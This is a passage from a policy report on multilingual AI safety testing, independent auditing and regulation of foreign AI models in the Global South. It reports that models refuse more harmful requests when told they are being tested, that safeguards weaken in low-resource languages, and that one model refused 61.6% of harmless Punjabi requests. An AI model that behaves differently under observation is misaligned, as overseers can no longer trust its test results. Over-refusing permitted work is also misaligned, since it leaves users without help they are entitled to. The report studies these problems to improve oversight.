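| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap between English and the African languages is about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two closed models at the top of the table lose much more in language quality than in safety. The three open-weight models below them have much larger safety gaps, but they are also far smaller than the best open-weight models, so the table does not show that openness causes the larger gaps.

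Even the best result is uncertain, because an OpenAI model graded another OpenAI model and may have favoured it. The scores are also averages across ten languages, so a strong result in Swahili could hide a weak one in Wolof. However, OpenAI and Google both now have stronger models than the two in the table, and those may do better.

Faruna's LSR benchmark showed a much larger drop. In January 2026, Faruna gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

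These percentages are unreliable for three reasons. With 14 requests, one answer changes the rate by seven points, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala is only about three answers. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages used culturally specific wording, so the comparison mixes the effect of language with that of wording. Faruna's software also recognised refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, so it could count a long refusal written entirely in Yoruba as harmful help, though it could also count a short harmful answer as a refusal.

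LSR's summary measure has a problem too. Faruna defines it as the share of English refusals that a model loses in another language, or

1 − (refusal rate in the other language ÷ refusal rate in English).

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The figures for the other three languages have the same error.

Still, Faruna documents one case in each West African language where the model gave harmful content but did not do so for the English version. LSR is therefore good evidence that such failures occurred in early 2026, but not of how often they occurred. The joint exercise by government institutes found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. They were weakest against deliberate attempts to get around them.

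### How well filters work

A ministry that runs an open-weight model may have to supply its own filter. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight filters and seven general-purpose models could apply written rules in ten African languages. The test drew on questions from a Google-led project involving 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an AI assistant. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put everything into the local languages. The test set had 2,307 examples.

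The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For example, if a filter catches 60 of 100 violations (60%) and raises 20 false alarms, then 60 of its 80 alarms are correct (75%), and its F1 score is about 67 out of 100.

| Model | Everything in English | Local conversation, English rules | Everything in the local language |
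|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

About half of the conversations break the rules, so a filter that flagged every conversation would also score about 67. By that standard, several of these filters are close to useless in the local languages. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight filter from OpenAI, scored almost 30 points higher with English rules than with translated ones. A ministry that uses it to check Hausa conversations might therefore get better results by writing the rules in English.

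Part of that difference may come from bad translations. Abdullahi and colleagues scored the translations automatically and set 70 out of 100 as the minimum. The translated rules averaged 93 in Swahili but 66 in Hausa, 54 in Yoruba and 43 in Igbo, while the conversations scored above 90 in all four. Onuoha and colleagues criticise the dataset for keeping the Hausa rules despite their low average. This is only partly fair, because Abdullahi and colleagues removed the test examples that scored below the minimum, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 examples to 98. They did not score the training examples, so bad translations may remain there.

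OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages before Abdullahi and colleagues did their own test. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that the filters matched the general-purpose models they were based on. But OpenAI used a translated general-knowledge exam, and it cautions that this does not directly measure how well the filters classify content. In UbuntuGuard's fully local test, the larger filter scored 13 points below the model it was based on. A government that took the 14-language result as evidence of a good filter, despite OpenAI's warning, would have been misled.

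UbuntuGuard did not test the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic run around their own closed models. Developers can also reduce the weakness it found with better data, since none of the tested models had been trained on African-language examples of this kind. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a separate filter for each language and tested how well it spotted unsafe requests. The English filter had an F1 score of 86.4, and those for ten South Asian languages scored between 83.6 and 85.1. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter on African data, and it performed competitively with models up to 30 times larger. A small filter is cheap to run, so for a health ministry the lack of data may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of chips.

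### Mixed results from India

Studies of Indian languages have produced mixed results. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, gave safe answers less often in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in better-resourced languages such as Hindi and Tamil. It also found that one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi, which makes a service useless to many of the people it is meant to help.

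*Inspect India Evals* (2026), however, reports that five models refused every harmful request in every Indian language tested. The paper warns that such totals can hide weaknesses in particular languages and recommends adding test questions. One of the five, the Indian model Sarvam-M, refused only 77% to 80% of harmful requests in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), so the perfect scores probably reflect an easy test.

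*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also shows that the direction of the gap depends on the model. Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 72% of harmful requests in English and 93% in Kannada, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B refused 81% in English and 64% in Kannada. English is therefore not always the safest language, although a high refusal rate may mean that a model refuses too many requests of all kinds.

When the study then told the four models that they were being tested, refusals rose for all of them in every language. For Qwen3 32B, the gap between English and Kannada shrank from 17 points to less than 3. If other models behave the same way, tests that they recognise as tests will make their safeguards look more equal across languages than they are in ordinary use.

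### What "evaluated across N languages" establishes

When a developer says it evaluated a model across a dozen languages, readers can conclude only that it ran some test in each. The model may have failed in some of those languages, and the test may not even have been about safety.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Several of these are major languages in the Global South, but none is native to sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. The list also omits Spanish and Portuguese, the main languages of Latin America.

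Anthropic reports only combined scores for the seven languages. Without its production filters, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and to 99.53% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions. If each language had the same number of requests, the API score could mean that the model did equally well in all seven, or that it scored 100% in six and only 63% in the seventh. The second case is unlikely, but the published score cannot rule it out. Under the same assumption, the lowest possible score for any language on Claude.ai is about 97%.

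The card's knowledge tests cover many more languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on an exam in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on a separate exam in English and ten Indian languages. These results are encouraging because a model must understand a request before it can refuse it for the right reason. But the OpenAI filter shows that safety performance can be poor even when knowledge scores are good. Anthropic's card covers only its own model, and OpenAI and Google may test other languages.

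Public datasets have similar problems. Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 of them and judged the Hausa, Swahili and French parts separately, 25 parts in all. Only six parts included a figure for how often that language's labellers agreed. One Hausa dataset has 986 prompts according to its paper, but only 300 in its public release. Four Swahili datasets share many tweets, so testing a model on two of them does not give two independent results.

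The audit is limited because one person judged each part, the search for datasets was not exhaustive, and the researchers could examine only public material. A developer may have better Hausa data that it has not released, and could show this by publishing a Hausa score and explaining who wrote and checked the questions.

### Harms that English test sets leave out

Even a perfectly translated safety test covers only the dangers its original writers thought of. A parent in Kano might ask whether to give a convulsing child a traditional remedy before going to hospital. An English test set could contain hundreds of medical questions but none about that custom. UbuntuGuard's expert questions cover local problems like this, such as the belief among some young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

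Local knowledge seems to matter even when language is not a barrier. When everything was in English, the models in UbuntuGuard made mistakes in 6.5% of cases about politics and government and 5.3% of cases about education. The difference is small, but we would expect it because a question about a Kenyan election depends more on local knowledge than one about homework.

Models can also mishandle questions about India's digital public services. *Inspect India Evals* tested them on Aadhaar (the national identity system), UPI (instant payments) and DigiLocker (official documents). Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M handled every case safely, but Qwen 2.5 32B did so in 60% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 40% and DeepSeek-R1 14B in 20%. All the scores are multiples of 20%, so the test may have had as few as five cases, and the ranking could easily change. But a general English test would probably leave out these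 services, even though a mistake about them could cost someone money or expose their identity.

Ethnic incitement is harder still, because its meaning depends on who says it and when. Researchers building one Kenyan dataset recruited local fact-checkers to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. The fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.13, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which came from a scheme designed to compare countries, more than the fact-checkers. A Hausa hate speech dataset reached 0.75, so native speakers can agree when the categories suit the material. A filter trained on the Kenyan labels would learn distinctions that local fact-checkers could not apply consistently.

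AfriGuard tried to avoid this by consulting experts on AI ethics in Africa before choosing ten categories of harm. Every model it tested scored below 60 out of 100 at naming the right category. A model can still correctly refuse incitement that it has put in the wrong category, but a ministry that wants to send suicide threats to a counsellor and election threats to the police needs the category to be right.

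Onuoha and colleagues found the most serious gap in tests about self-harm. None of the datasets they examined had self-harm material originally written in Swahili, and none had any in Hausa, even in translation. AfriGuard, which they did not examine, warned its reviewers that they might see such material, so some translated Hausa examples may now exist. But people often speak of suicide indirectly, and a question translated from English will not contain the phrases a Hausa speaker would use.

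## Who independently tests the AI systems used in the Global South?

Testing a model before release and auditing a service in use are separate jobs, and mostly different people do them. A Nigerian health ministry, for example, could not tell from a model's high safety score in Hausa whether its symptom checker sends the right children to hospital, because that also depends on the instructions the ministry gives the model, the nurses who read the advice, and which illnesses are common in the district.

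Tests before release look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers run most of these tests and invite some private testers and a few governments' AI safety institutes to take part. An audit is a structured, independent examination of one AI system's data, behaviour or effects, with documented findings. The auditor may be a specialist firm, a university laboratory, a campaign group or a court-appointed expert. A second-party auditor works under contract for the organisation that runs or funds the system, and so can usually examine its internal workings. A third-party auditor has no such contract and often has to rely on public information.

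### Who tests frontier models before release

The US government's testing centre has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements let the centre test models before and after their public release. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them.

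Regulators in other countries, such as Peru, learn little from this work because they cannot read the American test results or the procedure behind them. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its reports and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could now tone down unwelcome findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

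Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget of $10 million a year, but its access to models is less secure. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted an American review first "because they're American companies", as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

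The Trump administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but Britain, a close ally with years of experience in this work, still lost access because of a request that had no legal force. A newer institute in a country with less influence in Washington could hardly expect better treatment.

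### What Kenya, India, Brazil and Singapore have

Kenya and Singapore belong to the international network of these institutes, but India and Brazil do not. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British institute AISI, lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is one of Asia's richest economies, so Kenya is the only one of the ten members that clearly belongs to the Global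 South.

The network mainly works on methods. In July 2026, members finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model during a test. Kenya and Singapore also took part in the joint exercise that compared safeguards across languages. This work should help Kenya test any model it can access. But membership does not appear to bring early access to unreleased models, and the British account does not mention sharing them.

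Kenya joined a network of AI safety institutes although it had no institute of its own. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Segun and colleagues found in August 2025 that no African country had a dedicated institute. In July 2026, the Kenyan government opened a two-week consultation on a draft AI policy (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026)). The policy would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute to check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely used, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026). This would be closer to auditing than the American and British work, because the institute would examine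 the system a hospital or bank uses, not only the underlying model.

India has set up an IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on testing and standards. But one Indian company founder quoted in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) said the country's immediate need was the ability to test AI systems independently. Another specialist said such tests would have to cover regional accents, caste and religion as well as language. The title of an opinion article published a week later, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), suggests that not everyone thinks the existing body is enough.

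Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, but less than 0.5% of that goes to oversight and governance (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*). That is at most about $21 million over the whole plan, roughly a quarter of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets in one year. There appears to be no public agreement that would let Kenya, India or Brazil test American frontier models before release.

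Singapore has a working institute, which has written advice for the network on testing whole systems. The advice recommends realistic test environments, representative data, and measures of both the outcome and how the system reached it. A health ministry would find this more useful than most advice on testing models, but it would still need someone to run the tests.

### Fewer than twenty published audits in ten years

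In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, a July 2026 paper from the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. They are concentrated in social protection, health, education, justice and public security, and governments designed 60% of them in the past four years.

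These two figures are hard to compare. The 234 come from one region's public sector, and for many of them, the researchers who compiled the list could not find out whether they are still in use. The audit count covers more regions and includes commercial services. The paper describes eight cases that it treats as audits, two of them unpublished, but puts the strict total at "roughly ten to fifteen". GobLab, a group at a Chilean university, has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments of public systems. Counting each of these separately would give a looser total of twenty or more.

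Only three of the published audits examined a specific system used on the public, one in Brazil and two in Argentina. Even if all three systems are among the 234, auditors have covered little more than 1% of the list, or about 7% counting GobLab's assessments. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They do not explain how they searched, so they may have missed some, and governments may hold others they have never released.

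The three published Indian audits tested commercial face and speech recognition services, which performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. Anyone who buys such a service can test it this way, but a system that only a government department can use is much harder to examine.

### What the auditors found, and what they could not see

Robot Laura is a Brazilian tool that warns hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank paid Eticas to audit it, and the developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The tool was designed to raise too many alarms so that it would miss few patients. It predicted death for 31.2% of men, of whom 17.4% died, and for 26.2% of women, of whom 12.3% died.

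The tool worked worst for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, about 68% of its alarms were correct for men and 39% for women. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff about this group, adjust the tool and publish its error rates by sex and age. The bank published the audit in full. The audit found a problem that nurses could act on, but it used records from only one hospital, so the tool's performance in the other 39 hospitals remains unknown.

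A second Eticas audit, of a child-welfare system in an unnamed South American country, found more serious faults. The system scores 3.9 million children on 280 pieces of data about them, their families and their homes. Every month, local offices in pilot areas receive lists of the children with the highest scores. An international institution that had funded the system asked for the audit, and Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. Nobody released the report, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard were the first to publish its findings.

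The paper names four faults that it says recur across Eticas's work in the Global South, and the child-welfare system had all of them. One was that officials presented the score as a child's risk of harm, when the model actually predicted whether the authorities would separate the child from the family. The designers had tried five possible prediction targets and kept the one that the model could predict best. A child whose case never reaches the authorities counts as safe in such data, however bad things are at home.

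The model's designers also left 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents out of the training and testing data, but the system scored them anyway. Excluding indigenous status, a sensitive variable, did not remove bias. Indigenous children still got higher predicted risk, presumably because other data, such as income and place, contained much of the same information. The exclusion mainly made the difference harder to monitor.

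The remaining fault was a performance figure that looked much better than the system's alerts were. It takes some arithmetic to see why.

The paper documents all four faults only in the child-welfare audit, so the claim that they recur needs some caution. Robot Laura arguably shares the first, since it was trained on deaths in hospital rather than on every kind of deterioration. Eticas also audited a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies, but that report was never published either, and the paper gives almost none of its findings.

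In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that decides which records in different databases belong to the same person. A wrong match can cause a family to lose its welfare payments. Amnesty did not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings without a technical audit.

Outsiders have tested two systems in Argentina in other ways. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used the published description of a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in Salta province to reconstruct it, and found contaminated training data. The city of Buenos Aires could legally use its face recognition system only to look for fugitives. After two civil society groups sued, court-ordered experts found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. The Salta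 method works only if the designers have published enough detail, and nobody outside the Buenos Aires government could have found those searches without a court order.

### When most alarms are false

Two figures usually describe how well a screening tool works. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. If both are 90% and a clinic screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the condition, the tool flags 9 of those 10. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, or 99 people. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged, about 8%, have the condition.

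| Of 1,000 people tested | 1 in 100 has the condition | 20 in 100 have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 10 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 9 | 180 |
| Flagged wrongly | 99 | 80 |
| Missed | 1 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 69% |

The general formula, with prevalence as the share of people who have the condition, is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

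The same tool can therefore be useful on a hospital ward and a nuisance in a village clinic. If the ministry's symptom checker performed like this and 1 in 100 of the children had a dangerous illness, twelve families would travel to hospital for every child who needed to go. Moving a tool to a poorer country can, however, make its alarms more reliable and its all-clears less so, if a disease such as tuberculosis is more common there. In the table, about 1 in 900 of the people the tool clears has the condition at the lower prevalence, and 1 in 37 at the higher. A developer that tests a model before release cannot calculate any of this for the clinic, because it doesn't know how many of the clinic's patients are ill.

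The child-welfare system predicted a much rarer event, the authorities separating a child from the family, which happened to about 3 children in 1,000. Its reported area under the ROC curve was 0.94, which means that the model gives a randomly chosen separated child a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not separated 94% of the time. At the threshold used for alerts, however, the system flagged only 73% of the separated children.

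Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated from their families. If the system flags the 5% with the highest scores, it flags 5,000 children, including 219 of the 300. It misses the other 81, and only about 4% of its alerts are right. A flagged child is still about fifteen times as likely as the average child to be separated. That may justify a visit with an offer of help, but it would be very weak evidence for removing a child from home.

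The measure behind the 0.94 compares one child from each group and does not depend on how large the groups are, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right to argue that the rarity of the event inflated it. The problem with the score is that it does not show how many alerts will be right. The 73%, which the auditors wanted caseworkers to see instead, does not show this either. A caseworker with a list of names also needs to know about the 4%.

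The result for Robot Laura is also harder to interpret because women in the records died less often than men. Even if the tool were equally sensitive and specific for both, a larger share of its alarms for women would be false. Part of the gap between 68% and 39% may therefore reflect the difference in death rates rather than bias. But Eticas also found that the tool missed a disproportionate number of the women under 60 who died, which a lower death rate does not explain.

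### What this record can show about frontier models

Most of the systems in the audit record are not frontier models. The child-welfare model and Robot Laura were each built to predict one thing from a table of data, and others recognise faces or match records. The record therefore gives no estimate of how often frontier models fail in public services.

A few chatbots come closer. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia with GIZ, Germany's development agency, and some of the systems assessed use large language models. One is a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its team had tested its answers with prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics. But the team had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and no plan for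 incidents involving AI. It was also unclear who would be responsible for a harmful answer, since several organisations supplied the data, the models and the service.

The Penda Health study in Nairobi is much stronger evidence of how a frontier developer's model performs in practice, because it had a comparison group. But OpenAI took part in the study, so it was not an independent audit.

The older audits are still useful because several of the faults came from decisions that any institution makes when it deploys a model. For example, a ministry with a chatbot has to choose how to measure success. It could count how often nurses accept the advice, which is easy to record, although it wants to know whether the children recover. It could also test the service on patients in Lagos and then offer it to Hausa speakers in Kano. Even if the ministry leaves a patient's ethnic group out of the request,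 the model may still respond differently to a name or a dialect.

An auditor can look for all of these problems without the model's weights. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that an audit mostly requires examining what happened to people, and that the "black box" is largely a myth. This is encouraging for a ministry that rents a closed model, since the ministry and its hospitals hold the patient records. But the auditor may not be able to tell from these records why the model made a mistake. The developer can also replace the model a month after the audit, and the ministry would then have to repeat at least part of it.

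Independent audits may soon matter more. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that combines grants, Claude credits and technical help for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but want independent evaluation of the services it pays for. They worry that many of these services will depend on one company's model, measured against that company's own benchmarks.

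### Is money the obstacle?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits are rare because nobody requires or pays for them, not because the skills are missing. Every Eticas project in their record happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. They describe the projects as small and cheap, and the thirteen assessments found something to fix in every system. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development. As far as they know, none makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They want funders to impose that condition and to guarantee publication in the contract, before there are findings that anyone might want to suppress.

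Eticas has an interest in this conclusion because its commercial arm sells audits. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The paper discloses both facts, and they do not make its count wrong, but a firm that sells audits will naturally notice a shortage of customers before a shortage of auditors. Eticas's own projects show that money can bring in experienced auditors from outside, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly a country could train its own.

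The paper cites two historical cases as evidence that skills follow demand. American securities law created the modern financial audit industry in the 1930s. When medical journals began in 2005 to publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. In both cases, however, somebody with authority imposed a rule, and spending followed. A weak rule may achieve little. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published an audit.

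Segun and colleagues give more weight to capacity. They identify severe gaps in technical skills and governance in Africa, and report that only 26.8% of the states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* supports this view by citing a survey in which only 37% of people who called themselves algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit. It also calls state capacity "the binding constraint" in a heading. Galdon Clavell and Magaard mostly mean the capacity to act on a result. For example, a landslide warning may reach an office that has no way to alert the village. Auditing that warning system would change little until the office had the staff and phone numbers to pass warnings on.

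Data access and law look at least as important as money in these cases. Amnesty is a large organisation, but it lacked permission in Telangana. In Buenos Aires, a lawsuit produced access that the city would probably not have given otherwise. The child-welfare audit had both money and data, but the institutions that commissioned it could keep the report to themselves, so the public learned nothing from it for six years. Government institutes show the same pattern. The American centre has far less money than the British one but more secure access to American models.

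The funders' proposal is still a good place to start, because a development bank that pays for a system can demand data, an auditor and publication in the same contract, without waiting for a new law. This would have made a difference to the child-welfare report, but it would have helped Amnesty only if an outside funder had been paying for Samagra Vedika. The proposal also cannot cover services that governments buy with their own money or chatbots that people use on their own phones. An auditor needs the owner's consent or a legal right to inspect those systems.

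## What can a government do about a model that is built and run abroad?

A frontier developer usually keeps its computers, weights and senior staff in one or two countries. Regulators elsewhere have to act through what is within their reach, such as a hospital that uses the model, the patients' data, the public money that pays for the model, or the network that carries its requests.

### Rules for the organisations that use the model

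The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published a detailed draft of such rules on 30 October 2026. It would hold phone companies responsible for the results of all the AI they use, including systems they buy from others. Each company would need a safety committee, headed by a senior executive, to review its AI systems at least once a year (Kumar, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, 2026). The company would rate every system as high, medium or low risk and check that it works correctly, fairly and reliably before using it.

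Companies would also have to keep a central database of AI incidents and complaints, and report the serious ones to TRAI. According to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*, TRAI has not yet defined which incidents count as serious or set deadlines for reporting them. Comments on the draft, which is not binding, closed on 27 November.

This approach partly gets around the difficulty of regulating a company abroad. Reliance Jio, one of India's largest telecom operators, has offices, a licence and customers in the country, so TRAI can hold it to account no matter who trained the model. The database would also give an Indian regulator incident records that only companies hold today.

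But Jio would depend on the developer to explain why a closed model failed. A yearly review is also slow when developers replace their models every few months. In Kumar's example, a system that manages network traffic could be high-risk, while a chatbot for routine customer questions might fall into a lower category. A phone company is more likely to use a frontier model for the chatbot, so frontier models could get the lighter checks.

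Officials at India's IT ministry like the idea of leaving such rules to each sector's regulator. Free Press Journal reported that ministry sources said in November that rules could be "a little tight" in critical sectors, whereas a strict rule from the ministry would affect everyone. But sector rules would miss the many people who use chatbots without going through any regulated sector. Most Indians who use ChatGPT, for example, deal directly with OpenAI, which TRAI's draft does not cover.

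### Data protection, consumer law and liability

Data protection laws often apply to foreign companies that handle local people's information. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta complied, and the authority lifted the ban about two months later, after the company promised to notify users and make it easier for them to object. The fine was trivial for Meta, so it probably complied mainly to protect its position in Brazil.

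Not every data law would support such an order. India's 2023 act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which probably includes many of the posts a developer would want. Kenya's 2019 act is stricter about health records, which an organisation may process abroad only with the patient's consent and proper safeguards. A Kenyan ministry that sends patients' questions to a closed model overseas would have to meet both conditions, but meeting them would not ensure that the model gives good advice.

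Consumer law can also reach companies based abroad. Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta $220 million in July 2024, mainly over how WhatsApp handled Nigerians' data. One of its complaints was that Meta treated Nigerian users worse than users elsewhere. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The case concerned a messaging service, but the agency could apply the same law to a chatbot.

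People can also sue. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear a case against Meta over posts that, according to the claimants, contributed to killings in Ethiopia. The ruling settled only where the case could be heard. A mother in Kano who sued a developer because her child reached hospital late would still have to prove that the model's answer caused the delay. If she won and the developer had no assets in Nigeria, she would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

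Suing the local organisation that provided the service is usually easier than suing the developer abroad. Brazil's consumer code lets a customer claim compensation from a supplier without proving fault. The supplier can try to recover the money from the developer, but a small clinic that accepted the developer's standard terms may have given up that right. The clinic then bears the liability, even though it is less able than the developer to fix the model.

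### Public contracts and competition law

When a government is the customer, it can ask for contract terms that its laws don't require, without passing a new law. A health ministry could require several months' notice before the developer retires a model, prompt reports of incidents that affect its patients, safety test scores for Hausa, and permission for an outside auditor to run tests. This depends on finding a supplier that wants the contract enough to agree, which a small ministry may not be able to do.

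A contract is also weak protection against a foreign government. Contracts commonly excuse suppliers when an official order stops them from delivering, and the American export controls of June 2026 would have overridden any promise to keep Fable 5 running. The ministry would do better to require its software contractor to keep a second model tested and ready, which costs money but does not depend on the American government.

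Competition law can help ensure that a second model is available. In January 2026, Brazil's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend a policy that would have kept other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. Meta exempted Brazilian phone numbers within days, although it continued to contest the order.

Brazil may soon have stronger powers of this kind. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of its Congress, approved a bill on competition in digital markets in early December, but the Senate still has to vote on it. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said the bill would make room for new companies, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Such a law could stop a large platform from shutting out a Brazilian start-up's chatbot, but it would not address whether either company's model gives safe advice.

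### Conditions on entry

A government can also require services to meet conditions before operating in the country, and block those that do not. Indonesia requires online services to register, and in 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal and others that had not registered.

In January 2026, Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's frontier AI company, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X, the Musk-owned social network that hosts Grok, committed in writing to preventing misuse.

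This is a rare case in which a government in the Global South got a frontier developer to answer for its model's behaviour. Indonesia's own influence is hard to judge, because British, European and Californian authorities were investigating Grok at the same time. X had also announced new limits on image editing in mid-January, while the block was still in place.

Blocking a foreign model cuts off people who use it harmlessly, and determined users can get around the block with a VPN. Blocking also works much better on a public chatbot than on a model inside a hospital's software. The hospital's requests may go to a cloud company that serves banks and shops from the same addresses, so blocking those addresses would cut off the banks and shops too.

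### What lies beyond a foreign regulator

A government usually cannot enforce certain orders against a developer abroad, even if its own law authorizes them. Nigeria's parliament could empower a regulator in Abuja to inspect model weights stored in the United States, stop a training run there, read a developer's internal incident records, or make the company offer its newest model in Nigeria. But the regulator could not use these powers unless the developer cooperated or an American authority agreed to help.

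A regulator has somewhat more power over a company with a local office or data centre, because local staff can receive a summons and a court can seize local property. But an office like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic announced in India need not hold any model weights, and its staff may have no say over training.

No domestic law can prevent a sudden cut-off of access to a foreign model. India raised this problem with the US government in June 2026. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," said S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, according to the news agency ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026). American officials explained how they would keep access open for "trusted partners". Krishnan called this "an understanding", which is less than a binding guarantee, and the United States decides which partners it trusts.

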